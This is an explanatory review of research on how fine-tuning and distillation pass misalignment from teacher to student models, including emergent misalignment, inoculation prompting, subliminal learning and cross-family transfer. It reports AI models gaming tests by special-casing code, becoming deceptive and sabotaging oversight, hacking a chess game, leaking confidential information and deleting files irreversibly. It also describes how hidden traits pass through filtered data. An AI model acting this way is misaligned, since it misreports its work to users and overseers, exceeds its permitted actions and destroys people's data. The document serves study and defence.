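For GPT-4o, raising the share of bad examples from 20% to 90% added less than three points, so most of the misalignment was already present at 20%. Some remained even at 5%. The company's student constantly writes Python, so its normal work resembles the context in which these models misbehaved, whereas a general-purpose chatbot might rarely receive the coding prompt.

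The student may even learn from the good examples when to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones contained fish. The student gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. By analogy, if only the company's database functions are insecure, tests on other requests may miss the problem.

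The number of bad examples can matter separately from their share of the training data. Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Training on 59 of those examples (1%) had little effect, but training on 295 (5%) produced as much misalignment as the full set. Every training set contained only bad advice, so only the number of bad examples varied.

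Some examples did far more harm than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it makes to the weights with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. Removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the rate of misaligned answers to about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, because more influential examples then made up a larger share of the training. When they trained the student on only the most influential 1%, repeated to match the length of training on the full set, it regained most of the misalignment. A few bad targets can therefore do more damage if the company makes many passes over them.

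Training on good data afterwards reduces misalignment, but tests can overstate the reduction. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 benign examples and still found some misalignment under the coding prompt, although the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.41%.

### Gaming a test or a score

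Special-casing a test is less malicious than planting a security hole. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations of gaming flawed scoring rules in low-stakes tasks. The examples contained nothing harmful, but the models still became broadly misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues reproduced the effect and found that similar examples without the gaming did not cause it. The effect varies between models, though. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Taylor and colleagues found it to be weak or absent in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B.

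OpenAI's researchers found that gaming on real coding tasks had a more limited effect. The model did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. This may be the more relevant finding for the company, since a coding assistant that deceives its user could claim that a broken function works.

Tan and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after training on answers that showed only odd taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model still treats such answers as signs of malign intent. That explanation is hard to apply to examples this harmless, and the finding makes it harder to predict from the content which examples are dangerous.

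### Honest answers written under pressure

The obvious remedy for gamed tests is to filter out the answers that game them. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a perfect filter would be enough. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the listed test cases was wrong, so only a special-cased function could pass them all. In a system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its code, or it would get no reward. Under this prompt the model gamed the tests 28% of the time.

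Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones. A judging model did most of the filtering, and they caught two or three more gamed answers by hand. The final dataset had 146 examples. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt and another without it.

On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained with the prompt gamed the tests less often than the original model, while the copy trained without it gamed them more often than the original, even though it was trained only on honest answers.

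The likely cause is the reasoning traces, which the filter did not check. In half of them the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it said it intended to pass the tests, and in 20% it noticed that a test was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered a workaround for the faulty test in its reasoning, then wrote a correct function.

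To see how this gets past the filter, write $c$ for the pressing prompt, $z$ for the trace and $a$ for the answer. The student trains towards

$$q(z, a \mid s, c, a \text{ honest}),$$

but it reads only $s$. Suppose 40% of traces under the pressing prompt dwell on passing the tests, compared with 5% under an ordinary prompt. Suppose also that 55% of those traces end in a gamed answer, against 10% of the others, which gives the overall rate of 28%. After filtering, the test-focused traces still make up $0.4 \times 0.45 / 0.72 = 25\%$ of the data. The student learns to think about the tests five times as often as an ordinary prompt would warrant.

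The filtered examples also teach the student not to game a test after thinking about doing so, so the two effects work against each other. Which is stronger seems to depend on the student. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the same data without the prompt, GPT-4o gamed tests more often than before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, did so less often. But for every model, training without the prompt led to more gaming than training with it.

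The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues did not train a student on the answers without their traces, so the result may not apply to a company that stores only the finished functions.

### What this means for repair calls

A repair call can create the same mismatch if it presses the teacher to make a test pass and the company then stores the new function as a plain pair. The student could become more likely to write code aimed at passing the tests, even if every repaired function is correct. This is an inference from Azarbal and colleagues' result, which did not involve repair calls. A plain error message puts much less pressure on the teacher than a threat to withhold its reward, so the effect may be smaller or absent.

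The closest test of the idea without reasoning traces involved AI agents. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an agent using tools, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. Gemini then removed the harmful steps. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the original records, on the cleaned ones, and on a set Gemini wrote to be harmless from the start, then tested the model in a separate scenario where it could leak confidential information.

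| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with those actions removed | 24.6% |
| Records written as harmless | 15.5% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the intent behind the prompt had spread through the whole record. But deleting steps also leaves records with an unusual structure, which could itself affect the student. The test used one scenario prompt and one student model, and even the harmless records tripled the rate of leaking. The result makes the concern about repair calls more plausible, but the experiment didn't test that concern.

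The company could test this concern by training one student on repaired functions and another on functions from plain retries of the same specifications, then giving both students problems with a faulty test. Until then, it can word its repair calls to ask for a function that meets the specification, and let the teacher reply that the test is wrong. The concern is another reason not to train on traces from repair calls.

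### Inoculation prompting

Azarbal and colleagues removed a prompt that explained the behaviour in the data, whereas *inoculation prompting* adds one. The developer asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, such as code that works only on the given test, and leaves that instruction out when the student is in use. The student can then learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it generally.

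Tan and colleagues explain this through the loss. An instruction that makes a bad answer more probable lowers the loss on that answer, so training changes the weights less. For example, if a token's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.9, the gradient on its score (the number the model converts into a probability) shrinks from 0.95 to 0.10.

In one set of experiments, adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, gamed scores and odd aesthetic taste. The prompt had to describe the behaviour. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. The educational control probably worked for the same reason.

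The "evil" prompt protected Tan and colleagues' students against the broad misbehaviour but not the original fault, and they still wrote insecure code after training. To stop the fault itself, the company has to name it in the training prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2-7B on Python functions that hard-coded the expected result of a test. With instructions that asked for such code, the student gamed tests less and solved more problems correctly than a student trained without them. Two of the four instructions produced a student that programmed better than the starting model, although every training example hard-coded the test result. Unrelated instructions did much worse.

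In Azarbal and colleagues' post, a student trained on honest answers without the pressing prompt gamed tests nearly as often as a student trained entirely on gamed answers. Inoculation may also explain this small difference, because the second student was trained with the pressing prompt, which would have acted as an inoculation.

Choosing the instruction takes some testing. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that most strongly brought out the behaviour before training usually worked best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. The heuristic failed for Qwen2-7B, which showed no gaming under any instruction before training. Small changes in wording also mattered in an experiment on flattery, where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Inoculating clean data did not significantly harm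 task performance, but in one setting the student became worse at following instructions.

The larger problem is that the behaviour can come back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil" prompt and then tested it with other system prompts. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers, though not in the original model or in one trained on secure code. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the training examples. Inoculation reduced this to almost nothing in most runs, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the inoculation prompt was present.

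Bad training examples may cause more misalignment when a teacher model wrote them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false trivia answers with an inoculation prompt, then tested it with the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% when Qwen3-32B had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning traces and 6.3% when the same answers came without them.

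These differences may partly explain why Anthropic had more success. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and reasons throughout. Fine-tuning on another model's answers without their reasoning is less like those conditions.

For repaired functions, the simplest form of inoculation is to keep the error message in the student's prompt, as in the earlier repair examples, so that the prompt explains any attention to the tests. If the company suspects that some plain pairs contain special-cased code it can't find, it can add to those prompts an instruction that names the fault. It should then test the student both without the instruction and with prompts that resemble the instruction.

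## Hidden transfer between models with the same base

In most of the cases so far, a search of the training data could reveal what the student would pick up. OpenAI's staff found the goblins in their fine-tuning data, and the traces behind Azarbal and colleagues' honest answers contained open discussion of passing tests. In *subliminal learning*, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. For example, a student trained only on lists of numbers may start to name the owl as its favourite animal because a system prompt told the model that wrote the lists to love owls.

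Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model, whereas a student with any base model can learn to write a phrase such as "Certainly!"

### Owls in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) reported the effect, and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. The researchers start with one model and give a copy of it a trait, through a system prompt or fine-tuning. This copy, the teacher, generates data in a narrow domain, such as continuations of a list like "285, 574, 384". A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student, which is the original model without the trait, is then trained on the remaining answers. Finally, the researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

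According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models trained on a teacher's numbers named its favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answer 12% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't produce the preference by itself. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

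Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned teacher's lists, but the student trained on them still gave harmful answers. In another experiment, they had a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code write reasoning traces for mathematics problems, and kept only traces that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a malicious system prompt, trained the student on number sequences, and classed 29.55% of the student's valid answers as misaligned.

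The transfer doesn't seem to depend on meaning that the filters missed. Cloud and colleagues read many examples and asked language models to classify them, but neither method reliably detected the trait. Changing the student gives better evidence. Number lists written by GPT-4.1 nano passed the teacher's preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, which should also have been able to learn it if the numbers carried an ordinary hidden meaning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within the answers destroyed the signal, so their order matters too.

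GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the only pair of different models that passed preferences to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits more complex than a favourite animal, mainly with a teacher and student from the same base model.

The experiment closest to an ordinary fine-tuning pipeline used letter counting. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. This teacher then answered 11,000 everyday Alpaca prompts, and a filter removed anything about letters or spelling. A student with the same base, trained on the remaining answers, counted correctly 44.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on the unmodified model's answers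 to the same prompts. Restricting the adapters of both teacher and student to the attention layers raised the student's score to 59.8%, though the researchers acknowledge that this restriction is unusual in practice. A student with a different base, Nemotron-3-Nano, gained nothing from the Qwen teacher's answers, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control. It reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

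They also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where the only way to win is to hack the game. After training on 100,000 number sequences, its students attempted to hack in 58.3% of games. The original model did so in 10.9%, and no control student exceeded 7.3%.

In the chess experiment, the students matched the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. Training on text alone transfers much less. Dubiński and colleagues trained another teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none with male names. A student trained on text alone needed 4.5 million sequences and reached 17.0% at its best checkpoint. A company that buys text answers from a closed API therefore has some protection against hidden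 transfer, but letter counting transferred through text with only 11,000 examples.

### The shared-initialisation theorem

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why the base model matters. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be a model's outputs on an input $x$, and let teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a small step $\varepsilon\Delta$ that lowers its own objective $L_T$, where $\Delta = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. The student then takes one small gradient step to bring its outputs on $x$ closer to the teacher's. The input can be anything, including lists of numbers unrelated to $L_T$.

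The argument is short if the student minimises squared error. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$, so with learning rate $\eta$ the student's step is $\eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$. To first order, this changes the teacher's objective by

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0) \cdot \eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta = -\eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \le 0.$$

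A squared length can't be negative, so a small enough step doesn't move the student away from the teacher on the teacher's objective, whatever the input. If the teacher's objective was to prefer owls, such a step toward imitating its numbers either strengthens the student's preference for owls or leaves it unchanged.

The matrix $J$ appears twice, first to turn the teacher's change in weights into a change in outputs, and then to turn that back into a change in the student's weights. If the models start from different weights, the two matrices differ and their product can have either sign. The student would also have to close the gap between the two models' outputs that existed before the teacher learned its trait.

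The effect also occurs outside language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a second network with the same starting weights to imitate it. The second network learned to classify digits, even though its training included no handwritten digits and none of the first network's outputs for digit classes.

### Why the theorem doesn't predict the size

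For one small step, the theorem gives the sign of the student's movement in the teacher's direction, but that movement may be tiny. Suppose a model has two weights, the teacher has moved along the first, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the derivatives of the output on the training input are $J = (0.1, 1)$. The student's step is then proportional to $J^\top J\Delta = (0.01, 0.1)$, so it moves ten times as far along the second weight as it does in the teacher's direction.

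The size of $J\Delta$ depends on the inputs. For example, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that random numbers and gibberish passed on a bias more effectively than medical text.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that a teacher and student can share starting weights without transfer. Besides quantum models, Zhang and Chen tested ordinary networks that classified both digits and clothing. They taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's outputs on digits. With a very narrow network, the student swapped trousers and sandals at 41% of the teacher's rate. With two convolutional networks, a common design for images, essentially nothing transferred, because the change that caused the confusion barely affected the networks' digit outputs. In a separate experiment, transfer weakened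 once the teacher's weights had moved far from the shared starting weights, where the first-order approximation no longer holds.

Ordinary fine-tuning also takes thousands of steps, and the derivatives change along the way. With sampled text, the student imitates one token drawn from the teacher's distribution rather than the full distribution, so the argument holds only on average, and individual examples can push the student in the wrong direction. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the main owl experiment, because the teacher's trait there comes from a system prompt and its weights are unchanged.

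To measure how weak the signal in a single example is, Liu and colleagues scored 1,000 sequences by how much more likely the trait prompt made them, then checked how far one training step on each sequence moved the student towards the trait. The correlation between score and movement was only 0.05 to 0.27 across two models and two traits. They also sorted sequences into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and its student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging over a group removes noise and would raise the correlation anyway, but the result is consistent with a weak effect that accumulates over many examples. It also fits the observation in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

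### Divergence tokens

Most tokens in a list of numbers can't carry a preference, because the format determines them. After three digits comes a comma, whether the teacher loves owls or cats. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the signal to the few positions where the trait changes the choice. A *divergence token* is a token at a position where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. If each teacher picks its likeliest token, position $j$ is such a position for traits $b$ and $b'$ when

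$$\arg\max_k\, q(k \mid b, s, t_{<j}) \neq \arg\max_k\, q(k \mid b', s, t_{<j}).$$

Suppose that after "285, " the owl-loving teacher gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.34 and 7 a probability of 0.33, while for the cat-loving teacher these probabilities are reversed. The prompt has changed which digit is slightly more likely. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) explain in *Subliminal Steering* that such small differences add up over many samples until the student can learn the bias from them.

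Schrodi and colleagues tested this by leaving the divergence tokens out of the loss. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving them out eliminated the effect, so a small share of the tokens seems to carry most of the signal. In the `dedupe` function, `return` is nearly forced, but the teacher could name the set `seen` or `found`, so the name is more likely to be a divergence token.

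An earlier explanation was *token entanglement*, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated number tokens. But Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer when they trained only on tokens without this link.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is but not how it becomes a preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a trait prompt acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar direction. Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Preferences also failed to transfer for four animals whose direction had no effect on the original model. A single steering vector may not explain every case. In *Beyond Owls*, the best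 single vector for letter counting reached 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the best student, and got no answers right when the counts were higher than those in the teacher's training data.

### Is it an artefact of low-rank adapters?

Nief and colleagues made the strongest challenge to the effect's importance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences per dataset and varied the adapter's rank $r$, the width of its two thin matrices. The table shows how often the student's answers contained the teacher's animal.

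| Adapter rank | Cat | Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 10.9% |
| 16 | 29.8% | 17.3% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 16.1% |
| 64 | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Transfer rose with adapter rank and then fell, and it disappeared when they updated all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adapters and an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

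The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. The rank-8 student in the table named cats 39.0% of the time with the system prompt from its training, which identifies the model as Qwen. It named cats 2.6% of the time with no system prompt and 1.0% of the time with one that identified it as ChatGPT. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion about adapters. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in transfer across ranks with the shared rate. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the rise disappeared and the lowest ranks showed the strongest transfer. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time,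 while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

With 500,000 different examples, students of every rank acquired the preference strongly, as did fully fine-tuned students. Repeating a small dataset was much less effective than using more distinct examples. After 40 passes over 10,000 examples, high-rank students still preferred cats less than students that had made two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few constraints and little data can memorise individual sequences, whereas a constrained student has to find one simple change that accounts for all of them, such as adopting the teacher's preference. Consistent with this, a penalty on weight size made a rank-256 student acquire the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student trained without the penalty.

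Morgulis and Hewitt had already found transfer under full fine-tuning with only 10,000 examples. They used a trained steering vector to induce the teacher's bias instead of a system prompt, which gives a stronger signal. These two results show that subliminal learning doesn't need low-rank adapters. Nief and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning passes on little or nothing still holds for a prompted teacher and a small dataset. Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rate for each rank that produced the most transfer while the student still wrote coherent text. Their 87% is therefore closer to a worst case than to what a developer who tunes for task performance should expect.

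Their reply also doesn't explain the dependence on prompts, since they tested students with the same default prompt they had used in training. This resembles the conditional misalignment described earlier, because the company could miss a trait that appears in normal use if it tests with a different system prompt. The company's use of a low-rank adapter and a large set of distinct specifications offers little reassurance either, because Feng and colleagues found the most transfer under those conditions.

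### When teacher and student share a base

The teacher and student share a base when a developer trains a new version of a model on an earlier version's output and starts both from the same pretrained weights. The specialist checkpoints that some developers merge into one student also share its base. However, those developers use on-policy distillation, and Feng and colleagues consider it unclear whether their own results extend to related methods. The teacher and student can also share a base when a company fine-tunes a model through a provider's API on answers from the same model.

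Models of the same brand can have different bases. Two sizes of Qwen usually have separately trained weights, and a new generation that a developer pretrains from scratch shares no starting point with the last one. DeepSeek-R1's Llama and Qwen students had a different base from their teacher. The company's small model also has a different base from its teacher if it learns from another developer's frontier model. Some later experiments report hidden transfer between different bases, but it is usually weaker.

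Models with the same base can also differ in their post-training. Blank and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason at length. Steering either version with its own vector for a trait made it better at predicting number lists that the other had generated under the influence of that trait. This suggests that each version could detect the trait signal in the other's lists, but the researchers didn't train a student to confirm it.

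The teacher must also have acquired a trait that the student lacks. Control students trained on an unmodified copy's answers picked up no new trait. The company would face this risk in a second round of training, if its first student had learned to special-case tests and then wrote functions for a second student from the same base. The second student might inherit the tendency even if a perfect filter removed every function that special-cased tests. No experiment described here tested exactly this, but the chess result makes it plausible.

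Customers often can't find out which closed models share a base. Cloud and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do, partly because traits transferred between them. A company could run the owl experiment on its own pair of models, and clear transfer would suggest a common base. Finding no transfer would be weak evidence against a common base, because a poor choice of animal, learning rate or system prompt can hide the effect.

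## Transfer between model families and the defences tested

The company's teacher and student have different base models. Number lists written by a teacher usually pass on little or none of its disposition to a student with a different base. But full answers can vary in more ways than number lists, including what they mention, in what order and in which words, and recent experiments have found that they can pass on a disposition even when the bases differ.

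### Opposite dispositions passed on through science answers

Tang and Yen (2026) ran the most thorough of these experiments in *Imprinting*. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B towards opposite attitudes to human harm, using 22 unfinished statements with two possible endings each. For a statement about a change with a 2% chance of injury, one copy learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the other learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed. A third copy learned harmless habits in the same format, such as giving distances in metres instead of feet.

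They measured the result with ManagerBench, in which a model runs an operation and must choose between its goal and the safety of other people. In one scenario, an AI in charge of a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. *Harm avoidance* is the share of scenarios in which the model takes the safer option. It was 50.6% for the original Qwen3-32B, 24.9% for the harm-accepting copy and 56.3% for the harm-avoiding copy. The copy with harmless habits did not differ significantly from the original, and none of the three copies changed significantly on tests of knowledge or instruction following.

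The teachers then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and stored one correct answer from each teacher for each question. The training sets therefore had the same questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. All three have a different base model from the teachers, but Qwen2.5-7B comes from the same developer, so the other two are stricter tests. The table shows each student's harm avoidance.

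| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the two trained teachers' students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15.2 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The two trained teachers were 31.4 points apart, so about three quarters of that gap transferred to Granite. The students also improved at science. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on unseen science questions rose from 36.5% to between 54.8% and 57.9%, depending on the teacher, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect the harm-accepting teacher.

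Comparing the student before and after training could also mislead the developer. Ministral and Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before. Students of the original teacher avoided harm much more often, and only a comparison with them reveals the harm-accepting teacher's influence.

Tang and Yen repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B and Granite with two more random seeds. The gaps were in the same direction every time, at 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The figures in the table are therefore the largest of three for both students, and the averages are 23.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 for Granite.

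### Where the effect was weak or absent

The same experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher gave smaller gaps between students. The teacher's two trained copies were 26.8 points apart, nearly as far as the Qwen copies, but their students differed by 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral and only 0.3 for Granite, which had taken on most of the difference between the Qwen teachers. A shared developer doesn't explain the pattern either, since Ministral and its teacher both come from Mistral, yet Ministral's students differed less than Qwen2.5-7B's. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause, and a company can't predict from these results how much would transfer from its own teacher to its own student.

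On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model complies with harmful requests, the students' compliance did not vary consistently with their teacher. But the Qwen teachers barely differed on these tests. The harm-accepting copy complied with 5.5% of HarmBench requests and the harm-avoiding copy with 5.0%, so the students had almost no difference to inherit. The result shows that this disposition did not spread to refusals, but it does not show whether students would inherit weak refusals from a teacher that had them.

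The disposition did extend to some choices of tools. PropensityBench gives an agent a permitted tool that keeps failing and a forbidden one that works. When the forbidden tool's name revealed the harm, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student used it in 74.7% of the scenarios in which it called any tool, compared with 68.1% for the harm-avoiding teacher's student. Which student has the higher rate depends on how the benchmark scores unfinished scenarios, so this result is weaker evidence than the ManagerBench gaps.

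Tang and Yen deliberately trained both dispositions into the teachers. Their gaps measure how well ordinary answers can carry a strong contrast of this kind, and do not estimate what an unmodified commercial teacher passes on.

### Agents that learned to delete files

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a more concrete habit, deleting things. They created a teacher by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as listing directories. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including words beginning with "delet" or "purg". They trained the student on the remaining plans, then tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could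 delete something or choose a milder action such as archiving it.

A student that started from the same Llama model chose the destructive action first on 35.5% of these tasks, compared with 1.2% before training. Part of the increase came from the teacher's shorter plans, which had about 9 to 14 words and usually one tool call, while the original model's had about 65 words and three or four calls. A student trained on short plans learns to act immediately, and sometimes its first action is destructive. When the teacher had trained on random harmless tasks instead, its student's rate was still 16.4%. When the teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks with reversible tools in place of destructive ones, the rate was 6.9%.

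Dang and colleagues separated the two effects with an environment that carried out each command and let the agent investigate before acting. The original model chose destruction first in 3.2% of cases there, and both control students stayed within two percentage points of that rate. The student of the deletion-trained teacher still chose destruction first in 24.9% of cases. That student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the student whose teacher had used reversible tools.

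All of those models were Llamas, and the evidence for transfer to another family is weaker. Qwen2.5-7B chose the destructive action first on 16.2% of the ambiguous tasks before training and on an average of 25.5% afterwards, but the three training runs varied widely (35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%). The controls used only Llama students, and training on plans from the random-task teacher had raised the Llama student's rate by 15.2 points, more than Qwen's 9.3-point increase. The form of the plans could therefore account for all of Qwen's increase. In a smaller test with shell commands, the rate at which the Qwen student chose the teacher's preferred command first rose from 0% to 45%. That increase is much larger, but this test also had no Qwen control.

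When a prompt explicitly forbade destructive actions, the student models took them on 0% to 3% of tasks in every condition but one, where the rate was 14.1%. If the company fine-tunes a coding agent, it can therefore reduce the risk by prohibiting irreversible actions in the prompt, though not for actions it fails to anticipate.

### Teachers that nobody had modified

Tang and Yen's data also include students of the unmodified teachers. The unmodified Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios and the unmodified Mistral model in 36.8%. All three students avoided harm more often after learning from Qwen3-32B than from Mistral: 45.6% against 26.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 25.1% against 11.3% for Ministral, and 44.7% against 31.0% for Granite. These gaps of 14 to 19 points suggest that ordinary differences between teachers can affect how often their students avoid harm. But the two teachers' training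 sets may cover different questions, the teachers differ in much besides how often they avoid harm, and Tang and Yen did not design the study to compare them.

Dixit made a more direct comparison in the study of filtered agent records described earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote harmless records from the same tasks and instructions. The student leaked confidential information in 4.6% of runs before training, 11.0% after training on Claude's records and 15.5% after training on Gemini's. Training on a public set of tool-use examples raised the rate only to 7.3%.

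The 95% intervals for Gemini and Claude, 13.2% to 17.8% and 9.0% to 13.1%, narrowly avoid overlapping, but they account only for random variation in 1,000 answers from one trained student per teacher. Dang and colleagues got rates from 8.8% to 59.8% by changing the seed in a single configuration, so retraining with a different seed could easily produce a gap of 4.5 points. Claude judged the answers, but the gap was similar when Gemini judged them.

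Dixit's main experiment, in which removing harmful steps barely lowered the leak rate, also used a teacher and student from different developers. The teacher's harmful disposition came from its instructions, not its weights, so a company could create this problem by asking an ordinary teacher to play a hostile or careless agent.

CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, reported a result in July 2026 that seems to point the other way. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, then tested whether the student had also learned the teacher's evasiveness about sensitive Chinese topics. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the test used 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Models from four laboratories judged the answers.

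Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a second-hand account from a software vendor, reports avoidance scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The teacher scored 45.5 points higher on the Chinese topics than on the matched questions. The student's difference was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 afterwards, so the test showed no sign of transfer.

By Penligent's account, though, the teacher wrote only a short hint at the first mistake in the student's reasoning. The student then continued in its own words, and the loss covered about 100 tokens of that continuation. There were 176 such examples, while Tang and Yen's students imitated thousands of complete answers. A version of gpt-oss-120b that wrote its own hints improved about as much, so it isn't clear how much of the financial ability came from DeepSeek. The study is good evidence that this narrow method kept the evasiveness out, but weak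 evidence that students generally learn a teacher's ability without its behaviour.

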